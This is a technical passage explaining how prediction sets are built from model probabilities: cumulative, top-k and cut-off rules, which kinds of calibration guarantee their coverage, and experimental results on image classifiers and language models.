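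A base model can therefore be well calibrated on short answers and still drift in a long text. Passing a calibration test on human text is also weak evidence that the probabilities at token 800 of a generated story are calibrated, because the preceding 799 tokens may be unlike anything in the test.

### Access to token probabilities

Users can check or correct raw probabilities only if they can see them. Anyone who runs an open model such as Llama or Qwen can read the probability of every token in the vocabulary. Users of closed models see only what the provider returns, usually as natural logarithms called "logprobs".

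OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) describes a setting that returns the logprob of each token in the answer and of up to five of the most likely tokens at each position. This is enough to check the probabilities of the answer letters in a multiple-choice test, but not always enough to build a cumulative prediction set, because the five most likely tokens may have a total probability well below the target.

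Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, have made logprobs harder to get. A reply in the OpenAI forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* says that no OpenAI reasoning model had offered them since o1-preview. Another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes the error message for the GPT-5 series: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models." In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, however, a developer who wanted logprobs as a confidence score for classification could get them from both models by turning reasoning off. The list came back empty when the developer also required the answer to follow a fixed data format. On Google's forum, a user in *Get logprobs at output token level* reports that Gemini 2.0 Flash rejected a request for logprobs as unsupported.

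These are users' reports about particular models and settings, and providers change both often. A newer model may not offer logprobs even if its predecessor did, so anyone who wants to build prediction sets from a closed model has to try a request with the exact model and settings first. Repeated sampling, as in the tests of semantic confidence, works without logprobs. But it requires dozens of responses per question, and the share of responses giving each answer reflects the raw probabilities only if the provider samples at temperature 1 and does not exclude unlikely tokens.

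## What happens when labels are added until their probabilities reach the target?

The ranger's list of coyote and wolf came from the cumulative rule, which treats raw probabilities as if they were true. The rule gives lists that are too long when the model is underconfident. An overconfident model can lead to lists that contain the true label less often than the target, but it doesn't always, because the rule can only add whole labels. Their total probability therefore usually exceeds the target, and the excess can make up for some overconfidence.

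### The rule, step by step

For an input $x$ and a target of $1-\alpha$, the rule works as follows:

1. Sort the labels from the highest raw probability to the lowest.
2. Start with an empty set and a sum of zero.
3. Add the next label to the set and its probability to the sum.
4. If the sum is still below $1-\alpha$, go back to step 3. Otherwise, stop and return the set.

Write $f_{(1)}(x) \ge f_{(2)}(x) \ge \dots$ for the sorted probabilities. The set contains the first $L$ labels, and its predicted mass is $M(x)$, where

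$$L = \min\{m : f_{(1)}(x) + \dots + f_{(m)}(x) \ge 1-\alpha\}, \qquad M(x) = f_{(1)}(x) + \dots + f_{(L)}(x).$$

For the ranger's blurred picture, with probabilities of 0.60 for coyote, 0.35 for wolf and 0.05 for dog, the rule stops after coyote and wolf, which add up to 0.95. Kuchibhotla and Berk give another example, with probabilities of 0.43, 0.35 and 0.22 and a target of 0.70. The first label falls short of the target, so the rule adds the second, which brings the total to 0.78.

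*Calibrating AI Models for Wireless Communications via Conformal Prediction* (Cohen, Park and colleagues, 2022) defines the same set as the smallest one whose total predicted probability reaches the target. The two definitions agree because no $m$ labels have a higher total probability than the $m$ most probable ones. If the probabilities are the true conditional ones, this is also the smallest fixed set with the required coverage at that input, as Romano, Sesia and Candès (2020) point out in *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage*.

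The set's total probability exceeds the target $1-\alpha$ by less than the probability of the last label added, because the sum was below the target before the rule added that label. The excess is also at most $\alpha$, because all the probabilities sum to one. It is therefore at most 10 percentage points at a 90% target and 1 point at a 99% target.

### Sometimes dropping the last label

A randomized version of the rule removes this excess on average. After finding the set, it drops the last label with probability

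$$V = \frac{M(x) - (1-\alpha)}{f_{(L)}(x)}.$$

This is a valid probability, since the excess in the numerator is never negative and is smaller than the last label's probability. With probability $V$ the set has a mass of $M - f_{(L)}$, and otherwise it has a mass of $M$. The expected predicted mass is

$$V\,(M - f_{(L)}) + (1-V)\,M = M - V f_{(L)} = M - \big(M - (1-\alpha)\big) = 1-\alpha.$$

For the blurred picture, $V = 0.05/0.35 = 1/7$, so the ranger would drop the wolf one time in seven, and the expected mass would be $\tfrac{6}{7} \times 0.95 + \tfrac{1}{7} \times 0.60 = 0.90$.

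To explain the purpose of randomization, Angelopoulos and colleagues give the example of an image for which $k$ labels have 91% coverage and $k-1$ labels have 89%. Choosing between the two sets with a coin toss gives exactly 90%. They think the randomization matters little in practice, because it changes the set by at most one label.

However, that label can be the only one in the set. If the classifier gives coyote 0.97 on a sharp picture, then $V = 0.07/0.97 \approx 0.07$, and the ranger gets an empty list for about 7% of such pictures. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that, with a perfect classifier and true labels that are never in doubt, the randomized rule would return the right label with probability $1-\alpha$ and an empty set otherwise. Randomization is useful for comparing methods at exactly the same target, but someone who needs an answer would normally leave it out.

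### Coverage equals target plus overshoot minus error

Two quantities determine how far the coverage of these sets is from the target. The overshoot is the average predicted mass beyond the target. The error is the average predicted mass minus the true probability that the set contains the right label:

$$\text{overshoot} = \mathbb{E}[M(X)] - (1-\alpha), \qquad \text{error} = \mathbb{E}[M(X)] - P\big(Y \in C(X)\big).$$

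Subtracting the second from the first cancels the average mass and leaves

$$P\big(Y \in C(X)\big) = (1-\alpha) + \text{overshoot} - \text{error}.$$

This identity holds for every model and every distribution of inputs. It is useful because it separates the overshoot, which anyone can calculate from the model's outputs, from the error, which takes labelled data to measure.

The same error appears when people use the predicted mass to estimate how often a set fails. *Reliable Narrowband Interference Detection via Backward Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes a naive estimate of this kind for a radio interference detector. The estimate treats one minus the predicted mass as the chance that the set misses the truth. The paper warns that this is unreliable when the probabilities are miscalibrated. On average, the true miss rate exceeds the estimate by exactly the error.

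The table below applies the identity to five cases with a 90% target. The labels are coyote, wolf and dog. Within each row, every input has the same model output and the same true probabilities.

| Model's output | True probabilities | Labels in set | Overshoot | Error | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.60, 0.35, 0.05) | (0.60, 0.35, 0.05) | 2 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.95 |
| (0.60, 0.35, 0.05) | (0.57, 0.34, 0.09) | 2 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.91 |
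| (0.60, 0.35, 0.05) | (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) | 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| (0.60, 0.35, 0.05) | (0.92, 0.06, 0.02) | 2 | 0.05 | −0.03 | 0.98 |
| (0.49, 0.37, 0.14) | (0.60, 0.35, 0.05) | 3 | 0.10 | 0 | 1.00 |

The model in the second row is overconfident, but its sets still reach the target because the error is smaller than the overshoot. In the third row the error is larger, and the sets fall 10 points short. Cohen and colleagues write that the sets of an overconfident model tend to be too small to reach the target, but by the identity this happens only when the error exceeds the overshoot. With the randomized rule the overshoot is zero, so any overconfidence about the sets causes a shortfall of the same size.

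Underconfidence makes prediction sets larger than necessary. In the fourth row, the right answer is coyote 92% of the time, so coyote alone would have been enough. The rule also adds wolf because the model assigns coyote a probability of only 0.60.

In the fifth row, which uses the ranger's halved scores, the rule adds dog even though coyote and wolf already have a true probability of 0.95. The set then contains every label, and any model gives all the labels together a probability of one, so the error is zero. The unnecessary coverage appears as overshoot instead, so underconfidence does not always produce a negative error.

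If the predicted mass of the top $m$ labels is never higher than their true probability, for any $m$, then the set's true probability is at least as high as its predicted mass when the rule stops, so coverage is at least $1-\alpha$. But the true probability may have reached the target several labels earlier, and every label added after that makes the set larger than it needs to be.

### Full calibration is enough, and weaker kinds are not

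If a model is fully calibrated, its cumulative sets always reach the target on average. The proof uses the fact that the rule looks only at the model's output. All inputs with the same list of probabilities $s = (s_1, \dots, s_K)$ therefore get the same set, which we can call $A(s)$. Among these inputs,

$$P\big(Y \in A(s) \mid f(X) = s\big) = \sum_{k \in A(s)} P\big(Y = k \mid f(X) = s\big) = \sum_{k \in A(s)} s_k \ge 1-\alpha.$$

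The second equality holds by the definition of full calibration, and the inequality holds by the stopping condition. Averaging over all outputs gives $P(Y \in C(X)) \ge 1-\alpha$. The error term in the identity is zero for every output, so coverage equals the target plus the overshoot. Kazantsev, Moulines and colleagues (2025) prove the result for true conditional probabilities in *Adaptive Cumulative Mass Calibration with Conformal Prediction*. The proof above follows the same steps but groups inputs by the model's output.

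This result concerns only average coverage. With a target of 80%, the fully calibrated program that prints (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) for every picture has exactly 80% coverage, but its sets never include the label "dog".

Top-label calibration, the kind researchers usually measure, does not guarantee coverage. Suppose a model outputs (0.60, 0.35, 0.05) for every input and the true probabilities are (0.60, 0.15, 0.25). The top label is right 60% of the time, as predicted, so the expected calibration error is zero. With a 90% target, the prediction set contains the first two labels. Their predicted probabilities sum to 0.95, which overshoots the target by 0.05, but their true probabilities sum to 0.75, so coverage is only 75%. The 0.20 difference between the two sums comes from how the model divides the remaining 0.40 between the second and third labels, which does not affect top-label calibration.

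Cohen and colleagues write that cumulative sets have no guarantee unless the model is well calibrated, which they define by the top label alone. They mention that stronger definitions exist, but the example shows that this one is too weak to give the guarantee. Top-label calibration is enough for inputs whose highest probability is at least $1-\alpha$. Their sets contain only the top label, which is correct at least $1-\alpha$ of the time on average. Any shortfall in coverage must therefore come from sets with two or more labels.

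Checking each label's probability separately does not remove the gap either. The next model has four labels and two equally common outputs, and the target is again 90%.

| Output | True frequencies | Labels in set | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.70, 0.20, 0.10, 0) | (0.70, 0.10, 0.20, 0) | First two | 0.80 |
| (0.65, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05) | (0.65, 0.30, 0, 0.05) | First three | 0.95 |

The model always gives the second label 0.20, which is the average of its true frequencies, 0.10 and 0.30. It always gives the third label 0.10, the average of 0.20 and 0. The other probabilities are exactly right, so the model has both per-label and top-label calibration, but its average coverage is 87.5%. The rule leaves out the third label with the first output, the only one where that label occurs, and includes it with the second, where it never occurs.

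The rule can reach its target coverage without full calibration, because errors for different outputs can cancel and the overshoot can offset some of the remaining error. Kazantsev and colleagues therefore propose a condition that applies directly to the sets. They call a classifier "cumulative mass calibrated" if its cumulative sets have coverage of at least $1-\alpha$ for every value of $\alpha$. An underconfident model with needlessly large sets can also meet this condition.

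### When the top label alone passes the target

The overshoot can be large when a model is very confident. Suppose a classifier gives its top label a probability of 0.97 on every input and is right 93% of the time. It is overconfident by 4 points, but with a 90% target each set contains only the top label and coverage is 93%. The overshoot is 0.07 and the overconfidence is 0.04, so coverage is $0.90 + 0.07 - 0.04 = 0.93$.

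The same classifier misses a target of 95%. The top label's probability still exceeds the target on its own, so the sets don't change and coverage stays at 93%. The overshoot is now only 0.02, which is too small to offset the error of 0.04. A successful test at 90% is no evidence that sets from the same model will reach a higher target.

Without randomization, a cumulative set always contains the top label, so its coverage can never be lower than the model's accuracy. If accuracy is above the target, overconfidence cannot push coverage below the target. Kazantsev and colleagues tested a ResNet-56 that was 94.4% accurate on CIFAR-10, and its 90% sets had 96.4% coverage.

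When accuracy is low, the same behaviour does much more harm. If the top label has a raw probability above the target, the rule returns that label alone, however often it is wrong. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right only 55.6% of the time on one set of questions, with an average confidence of 0.999. At most about 1% of its answers could have had a confidence below 0.90, because more would have pulled the average below 0.999. Nearly all 90% sets built from these confidences would therefore contain a single answer. Even if every larger set contained the right answer, coverage would be about 57% at most.

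Language models often give one token most of the probability, for example in the middle of a common phrase. *Conformal Nucleus Sampling* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Goldberger, 2023) studied cumulative (top-p) sets in the OPT models and found that the models were most overconfident at the positions where they appeared most certain. The true next token at these positions was often a function word, such as "the" or "of". The models gave high probability to a few such words, while the words that occurred were more varied.

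Ravfogel and colleagues note that the top token can have a probability above 0.9 at these positions, and they conclude that changing the size of the set cannot calibrate it. This is true if the token is right more often than the target requires, because a non-empty set cannot have fewer than one token. If the token is right less often than the target requires, a threshold above its probability adds more tokens. But for a token with a probability of 0.9999, the threshold would have to exceed 0.9999, which would make the sets at less certain positions very large.

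They also define overconfidence differently from most work on calibration. They call a model overconfident if the lowest threshold at which its sets reach the target coverage is higher than the target. The classifier that gives 0.97 and is right 93% of the time is overconfident by the usual definition but underconfident by theirs. Any threshold up to 0.97 produces the same one-label sets with 93% coverage, so even a threshold near zero is enough for a 90% target.

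### Why sets swell when there are thousands of labels

When there are thousands of labels, the rule may have to add hundreds of very small probabilities to gain the last few percentage points, whereas with three labels it adds at most two after the first. Suppose a classifier with 1,000 labels gives its top label 0.88 and divides the remaining 0.12 equally among the other 999, so each gets about 0.00012. The top label is in fact correct 88% of the time. In the other 12% of cases, the correct label is always one of three similar animals, each with a true probability of 0.04, but the classifier's probabilities do not distinguish these three from the other 996.

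Someone who knew the true probabilities could reach 90% with two labels, since $0.88 + 0.04 = 0.92$. The classifier's cumulative set needs 167 labels in addition to the first one, because $0.02 / 0.00012 \approx 167$. If it breaks the ties at random, it includes each of the three animals with a probability of about one in six, and coverage is

$$0.88 + 0.12 \times \frac{167}{999} \approx 0.90.$$

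Coverage is almost exactly on target, so a user who checked only coverage would notice no problem. But the set contains 168 labels instead of 2. For a 95% target, it would contain 584 labels, while the true probabilities would need only 3.

The order of a real classifier's least probable labels can be almost as arbitrary as if they were tied. Angelopoulos and colleagues call this the permutation problem and attribute it to noise in the small probabilities. Among the ImageNet classifiers they tested, Inception had the largest cumulative sets. These averaged 75 labels for a 90% target, although its six or seven most probable labels would have been enough for 90% coverage. Some later methods therefore penalize labels far down the list.

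Large sets also often miss the true label for the hardest pictures. Angelopoulos and colleagues looked at pictures whose true label ResNet-152 ranked below 100th. With a threshold adjusted on held-out data to give 90% coverage overall, the sets for these pictures averaged 97 labels but contained the true one only 23% of the time.

The vocabularies of language models are larger still. Kotla and Kotla (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, tested Gemma-2B, which has 256,000 tokens, on predicting the first token of an answer. The sets averaged 847 tokens, but the threshold was 0.985, chosen on held-out data to reach 90% coverage. A plain threshold of 0.90 would give smaller sets.

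They attribute the size mainly to the many tokens that almost never occur in text, but their own measurements suggest that most of the growth came from tokens ranked between 100 and 1,000. The hundred most probable tokens had about 96% of the probability, so the rule had to add tokens from this range to reach its threshold of 98.5%. All the tokens ranked below the first thousand had only 0.03% between them on average, too little to make much difference.

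A set can be large even when the probabilities are correct. After "Her name was", hundreds of tokens may be reasonable, so reaching 90% would take a long list even under the true distribution. Only a comparison with the true probabilities, or with other sets that achieve the same coverage, can show how much larger the set is than necessary.

When probabilities are small, overshoot also does little to offset a model's overconfidence. The overshoot is always smaller than the probability of the last label added. If that label is a token with a probability of 0.0001, the overshoot at that position is less than 0.01 percentage points. Even slight overconfidence about the sets' total probability then puts coverage below the target by almost the same amount, so a language model's sets can be very large and still miss the target.

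## What happens with a fixed number of labels or a fixed cut-off?

The cumulative rule stops based on the sum of the raw probabilities, so it relies on that sum being accurate. A top-k set depends only on the ranking of the labels, so its coverage is the top-k accuracy, the share of cases in which the true label ranks among the first $k$.

Suppose the ranger always lists two animals. Halving the classifier's scores changes the probabilities but not their order, so the list is still coyote and wolf. If the true probabilities are (0.50, 0.30, 0.20), the list contains the right animal 80% of the time, whether or not the scores are halved. Any scores that rank the labels correctly give the same top-k sets as the true probabilities, as Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2021) note in *Set-valued classification*, a survey of rules for choosing label sets.

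Lorieul, Joly and Shasha (2021), in *Classification Under Ambiguity*, applied temperature scaling to a network trained on CIFAR-10. This reduced the cross-entropy from 0.379 to 0.244, but the top-$k$ error, averaged over all $k$, stayed at 1.28%. Two corrections that are more flexible and can change the ranking gave average errors of 1.29% and 1.26%.

The ranking can also be wrong. Lorieul and colleagues prove that a model's top-k sets lose at most $\sqrt{2 \times \text{excess}}$ in coverage compared with the $k$ truly most probable labels, where the excess is the cross-entropy above its minimum. This is a weak guarantee, since an excess of only 0.02 nats allows a loss of 20 points. In their experiments the ranking was much better than the bound guarantees. When they trained a ResNet-44 on CIFAR-10, its top-k error kept falling after its validation loss had started to rise.

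### Choosing k from the predicted mass

Raw probabilities can still mislead someone who uses them to choose $k$ or judge how reliable the sets are. Suppose two models rank the labels identically on every input, but one is overconfident and the other underconfident.

| $k$ | Average predicted mass, overconfident model | Average predicted mass, underconfident model | Coverage of both |
|---|---|---|---|
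| 1 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.94 |

A user who wants 90% coverage and chooses $k$ by predicted mass would pick $k = 2$ for the overconfident model and get 82% coverage. For the underconfident model, the same user would pick $k = 5$, although four labels are enough. Counting how often the true label ranks among the first $k$ in labelled data gives the right answer, $k = 4$, for both models.

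The predicted mass would be a sound guide if it were calibrated. Write $T_k(x)$ for the top-k set and $M_k(x)$ for its predicted mass. The condition is

$$P\big(Y \in T_k(X) \mid M_k(X) = m\big) = m \quad \text{for every } m.$$

Among all inputs whose top three labels have probabilities that add up to 0.90, the true label should be one of those three 90% of the time. When only the top label is used ($k = 1$), this is top-label calibration. *Class-wise and reduced calibration methods* (2022) treats the case of general $k$ as a two-label problem, in which the true label is either inside the top-$k$ set or outside it, so the usual reliability diagram still works.

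Rahimi, Mensink and colleagues (2020), in *Post-hoc Calibration of Neural Networks by g-Layers*, prove that full calibration implies this condition for every $k$. Top-label calibration does not imply it, since a model in the last section was top-label calibrated but its two-label sets had a predicted mass of 0.95 and a coverage of 0.75. *A Confidence Interval for the $\ell_2$ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) defines a stricter condition, under which each of the top $k$ labels must also occur with its own predicted probability. This stricter condition is equivalent to top-label calibration when $k = 1$ and to full calibration when $k$ is the number of labels.

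### Too many labels for easy inputs, too few for hard ones

Even with perfect probabilities, a fixed $k$ suits only some inputs. Lorieul and colleagues give an example with six labels, in which a third of the inputs have only one possible label, a third have two equally likely labels, and a third have three equally likely labels. Top-2 sets include an unnecessary label for every input in the first group and omit the true label for a third of the inputs in the last group, so their coverage is $1 - \tfrac13 \times \tfrac13 \approx 89\%$. Sets that contain exactly the possible labels for each input also average two labels, but they always include the true one.

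A fixed set size works as well as a variable one if all inputs are about equally ambiguous. Lorieul and colleagues prove that top-k sets do as well as any sets of the same average size when a single number lies between the $k$-th highest true probability and the next one on every input. In real data, ambiguity usually varies more between inputs. With a ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet, they kept every label above one common cut-off, chosen so that the sets averaged five labels. These sets missed the true label about 37% less often than top-5 sets. Three quarters of them had fewer than five labels, while 5% had more than 20. With sets averaging three labels, the reduction was about 41% for butterflies and moths and 16% for plants and for fungi.

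### A cut-off of α does not give coverage of 1−α

The variable-size sets in that experiment are cut-off sets. Setting the cut-off $t$ equal to $\alpha$ can give less than $1-\alpha$ coverage, because the chances of the dropped labels add up. For a 90% target, this cut-off drops every label with less than a 10% chance of being right. Suppose one label has a true probability of 0.55 and five others have 0.09 each. A cut-off of 0.10 keeps only the first label, so coverage is 55%.

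A cut-off that is safe whatever the true probabilities are has to be much lower. With $K$ labels, at most $K - 1$ fall below a cut-off of $\alpha/(K-1)$ (for $\alpha$ up to one half), and their total probability is less than $\alpha$. With six labels and a 90% target, this cut-off is 0.02. With a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, it is about 0.0000004, which may admit thousands of tokens.

The mistaken rule resembles a correct one, which may be why people use it. *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels* (Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman, 2016) describes a version of conformal prediction that compares $\alpha$ with a rank, which is roughly the share of held-out examples whose true label had a raw probability no higher than the candidate label's. Keeping the labels whose rank exceeds $\alpha$ does give average coverage of at least $1 - \alpha$.

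### Finding the cut-off without labels

If the raw probabilities were right, a user could find a suitable $t$ from unlabelled inputs $x_1, \dots, x_N$. The coverage at each input would equal the predicted mass of its set, so average coverage would be close to

$$\bar{M}(t) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \; \sum_{k:\, f_k(x_i) \ge t} f_k(x_i).$$

The user would lower $t$ until this average reached the target. Suppose half of the inputs are easy, with one label that is certainly right, and the other half are hard, with true probabilities of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.05 for each of the other four labels. The average is $(1 + 0.60)/2 = 0.80$ at $t = 0.60$ and $(1 + 0.80)/2 = 0.90$ at $t = 0.20$, so a 90% target gives a cut-off of 0.20.

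The next table shows the same procedure with models that are right about the easy inputs but not always about the hard ones.

| Model's output on hard inputs | Cut-off chosen | Average predicted mass | Coverage | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.20, four at 0.05 (correct) | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.5 |
| 0.80, 0.12, four at 0.02 (overconfident) | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.0 |
| 0.40, 0.24, four at 0.09 (underconfident) | 0.09 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.5 |

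The overconfident model leads to a cut-off that is too high, so coverage falls 10 points short. The underconfident model leads to one that is too low, so every hard input gets all six labels. A cut-off of 0.12 for the first model and 0.24 for the second would have produced the correct sets, but finding those values requires labelled data.

A model can also overestimate some probabilities and underestimate others. *CalArena* (2026) describes a model that predicts 0.6 where the true frequency is 0.5 and 0.9 where it is 0.99. With a cut-off of 0.8, its sets contain only labels whose probabilities are too low, so coverage is higher than the predicted mass. A cut-off of 0.55 also includes labels whose probabilities are too high, and if these are common enough, coverage falls below the predicted mass. So if we know only that a model is overconfident on average, that alone doesn't tell us whether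 coverage at a particular cut-off will be above or below the predicted mass.

Unlabelled data are more dependable for controlling the size of the sets, because counting the labels in a set does not require knowing the true label. Denis and Hebiri (2016) use them this way in *Confidence sets with expected sizes for Multiclass Classification*. In experiments on ImageNet by Chzhen and colleagues, setting a cut-off for a given average size also took fewer examples than setting one for a given error rate.

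Cut-off sets depend on more than the ranking within each input, because one cut-off compares probabilities across inputs. Suppose a label has probability 0.45 on one picture, where five other labels share the rest equally, and another label has 0.40 on a second picture, where the other two labels have 0.40 and 0.20. Halving the scores turns 0.45 into 0.29 and 0.40 into 0.37. Before the change, a cut-off could include the first label without the second, but now any cut-off that includes the first also includes the second. The effect was tiny in Lorieul and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, where temperature scaling changed the average error of sets with a given average size from 0.88% to 0.87%.

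### Per-label calibration is enough for a cut-off

Choosing $t$ by predicted mass doesn't require the true conditional probabilities, or even full calibration. If a model has per-label calibration, the average predicted mass of its cut-off sets equals their coverage for every $t$. To prove this, write coverage as a sum over labels. The true label is in the set when, for some $k$, the label is $k$ and $f_k(X) \ge t$, so

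$$P\big(Y \in C(X)\big) = \sum_k P\big(Y = k,\; f_k(X) \ge t\big) = \sum_k \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbf{1}\{f_k(X) \ge t\}\; P\big(Y = k \mid f_k(X)\big)\Big].$$

The second equality holds because $f_k(X)$ alone determines whether label $k$ is in the set. Per-label calibration means that $P(Y = k \mid f_k(X)) = f_k(X)$, and substituting this gives

$$P\big(Y \in C(X)\big) = \sum_k \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbf{1}\{f_k(X) \ge t\}\; f_k(X)\Big],$$

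which is the average predicted mass.

The proof fails for the cumulative and top-k rules because whether a label is in the set also depends on the other labels' probabilities. The following model has per-label calibration and produces two outputs equally often.

| Output | True frequencies |
|---|---|
| A: (0.65, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05) | (0.65, 0.30, 0, 0.05) |
| B: (0.40, 0.20, 0.10, 0.30) | (0.40, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30) |

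Three rules give these results:

| Rule | Labels in set for A | Labels in set for B | Average predicted mass | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off at 0.15 | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 4 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Top-2 | 1, 2 | 1, 4 | 0.775 | 0.825 |
| Cumulative, 90% target | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 4 | 0.925 | 0.875 |

Both outputs give label 2 a probability of 0.20, which is 0.10 too low in A and 0.10 too high in B. Any cut-off includes label 2 in both or in neither, so the errors cancel. The top-2 rule includes it only in A. The cumulative rule misses its target because, as in the last section, it includes label 3 only in A, where that label never occurs.

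The proof uses only probabilities at or above $t$, so errors in the thousands of smaller ones do not affect the result. We can also pool the labels, so it is enough that, among all pairs of an input and a label with a probability of 0.20, the label is the true one 20% of the time, and likewise for every other value from $t$ upwards. Pooling makes the condition practical to test for a language model, because most of its tokens are too rare to check one by one.

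The usual top-label ECE is a poor substitute for such a test. Kumar and colleagues mention studies in which temperature scaling gave better top-label calibration but worse per-label calibration than a correction with separate parameters for each label.

### The smallest sets, with uneven coverage

Sadinle and colleagues prove that if the probabilities are the true conditional ones and no probabilities tie exactly at the cut-off, cut-off sets have the smallest average size among all sets with the same average coverage. Adding a label to the set for one input increases that set's size by one and its coverage by the label's true probability. Taking the most probable labels first, across all inputs together, therefore reaches the target coverage with the smallest average size. The cut-off is the probability of the last label taken.

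With the true probabilities of the easy and hard inputs above, a cut-off of 0.20 reaches 90% coverage with 1.5 labels on average. The cumulative rule averages 2.5 labels because it must reach 90% on the hard inputs too, which means adding two labels with a probability of only 0.05 each. Its sets are larger partly because its overall coverage is higher, at 95%, but the randomized version, which has exactly 90% coverage, still averages 2.45 labels.

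This saving lowers coverage to 80% for the hard inputs, while the easy ones have 100%. Coverage can be much lower for rare labels. Sadinle and colleagues consider two labels, one with 95% of the cases and the other with 5%. A single measurement follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on −1 for the common label and +1 for the rare one. For a 90% target, the best cut-off is about 0.86. The sets then contain the common label in about 94% of its cases and the rare label in only 9%. About 8% of the sets are empty.

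Sadinle and colleagues suggest replacing an empty set with the most probable label. Lowering the cut-off to $1/K$ also prevents empty sets, since the highest of $K$ probabilities is never below that, but it can make the sets very large when there are many labels. For rare labels, Sadinle and colleagues recommend a separate cut-off for each label.

*Empirically Validating Conformal Prediction on Modern Vision Architectures Under Distribution Shift* (Kasa and Taylor, 2023) measured this unevenness on PlantNet-300k, a collection of plant photographs in which 80% of the species account for 11% of the pictures. It used labelled data to set the thresholds for both cut-off and cumulative sets, so overall coverage was within 0.2 percentage points of the 90% target in every row of the table.

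| Network and rule | Coverage averaged over species | Species below 90% | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, cut-off | 51% | 72% | 1.5 |
| ResNet-152, cumulative | 65% | 57% | 3.7 |
| DeiT-B, cut-off | 54% | 66% | 1.3 |
| DeiT-B, cumulative | 71% | 47% | 4.7 |
| ViT-B, cut-off | 46% | 74% | 1.6 |
| ViT-B, cumulative | 74% | 43% | 12.4 |

The cut-off sets were much smaller but had poor coverage for the rarer species. The share of species with coverage below 90% is noisy, because a species with a single test picture can only score 0% or 100%. The average coverage over species is less noisy, and it was lower for the cut-off sets with all three networks.

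### Why text generators discard unlikely tokens

Language models use the same rules to generate good text. To write a token, a program can keep the $k$ most probable tokens, or all tokens above a minimum probability, rescale their probabilities to sum to one and draw from them. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, proposed top-p sampling because they found the tail of the distribution unreliable, and they judged it by the quality and diversity of the text. Leaving out a word that people sometimes use does little harm to a story, but a prediction set without that word is wrong whenever the word occurs, so the quality of the text is no evidence of coverage.

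One reason to distrust small token probabilities is the softmax bottleneck. A language model represents the text so far as a list $h$ of $d$ numbers and multiplies it by a fixed matrix $W$ to get one score per token. In GPT-2, $d$ is around a thousand and the vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens. A table of these scores, with one row per token and one column per context, has a rank of at most $d$, meaning that every column is a combination of at most $d$ basic columns. Converting the scores to log-probabilities with softmax subtracts a single number from each column, which adds at most one to the rank. If the table of true log-probabilities has a rank above $d + 1$, training cannot make the model's table match it.

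In *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) illustrate this with three tokens and $d = 1$. Their matrix is $W = (0.55, 0.71, 0.29)$, so the model can only produce distributions that lie on one curve. If the true probabilities are (0, 0.70, 0.30), the model minimizes cross-entropy by predicting about (0.33, 0.50, 0.17), which gives a third of the probability to a token that never occurs.

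Finlayson and colleagues also show when a cut-off protects against such errors. Suppose the model never gives any token less than $e^{-\delta}$ times its true probability $p_i$. All the tokens other than $i$ then receive at least $e^{-\delta}(1 - p_i)$ in total, which leaves at most $1 - e^{-\delta}(1 - p_i)$ for token $i$. Its probability is therefore too high by at most

$$(1 - e^{-\delta})(1 - p_i) \le 1 - e^{-\delta}.$$

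For $\delta = 0.01$, this limit is about 0.01. An error of that size hardly matters for a token with a probability of 0.50, but a token with a probability of 0.005 might never occur. A cut-off of 0.01 removes every impossible token, but also possible ones. If 500 reasonable continuations have a true probability of 0.0008 each, the cut-off discards 40% of the coverage.

Nobody knows $\delta$ for a real model, and no cut-off can correct a wrong ranking. In the three-token example, any cut-off that removes the impossible token at 0.33 also removes the one at 0.17, whose true probability is 0.30. Finlayson and colleagues therefore tried using $W$ to work out which tokens must have a positive true probability. With strict settings on four sizes of GPT-2, this brought the generated text closer to human text on an automatic measure, for example from 87.1 to 89.6 for the largest model. Human judges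 barely preferred it. The gain suggests that the bottleneck causes some of the errors in GPT-2's probabilities. Its effect in current models is less clear, and Finlayson and colleagues expect the errors to have many other causes.

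## How far do these sets miss their target in experiments?

In tests on ordinary photographs, the coverage of cumulative sets has fallen at most one or two percentage points below the target. On distorted pictures it has fallen 10 points or more below it. With language models, coverage has been above the target in some tests and below it in others.

Coverage equals the target plus the overshoot (predicted mass minus the target) minus the error (predicted mass minus the true coverage). Few experiments report the predicted mass, but the overshoot is always between zero and $\alpha$, so the target and coverage are enough to bound the error. If sets with a 95% target have 85% coverage, for example, their predicted mass was 10 to 15 points too high.

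### Nine networks on ImageNet

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested nine standard image classifiers on ImageNet, which has 1,000 labels. They first applied temperature scaling to correct the probabilities, then used the randomized cumulative rule to build the sets. In each of 100 trials, they drew 20,000 labelled pictures to fit the temperature and another 20,000 to measure coverage.

The table also gives the size of a top-k set that reaches the same target. These sizes are not whole numbers because the researchers mixed two neighbouring values of $k$ to hit the target exactly.

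| Network | Coverage, 90% target | Labels | Top-k size for 90% | Coverage, 95% target | Labels | Top-k size for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-101 | 88.9% | 17.1 | 2.4 | 93.8% | 36.4 | 5.6 |
| ResNet-152 | 89.5% | 9.8 | 2.6 | 94.3% | 19.6 | 6.4 |
| ResNet-101 | 89.6% | 10.3 | 2.8 | 94.4% | 20.6 | 6.8 |
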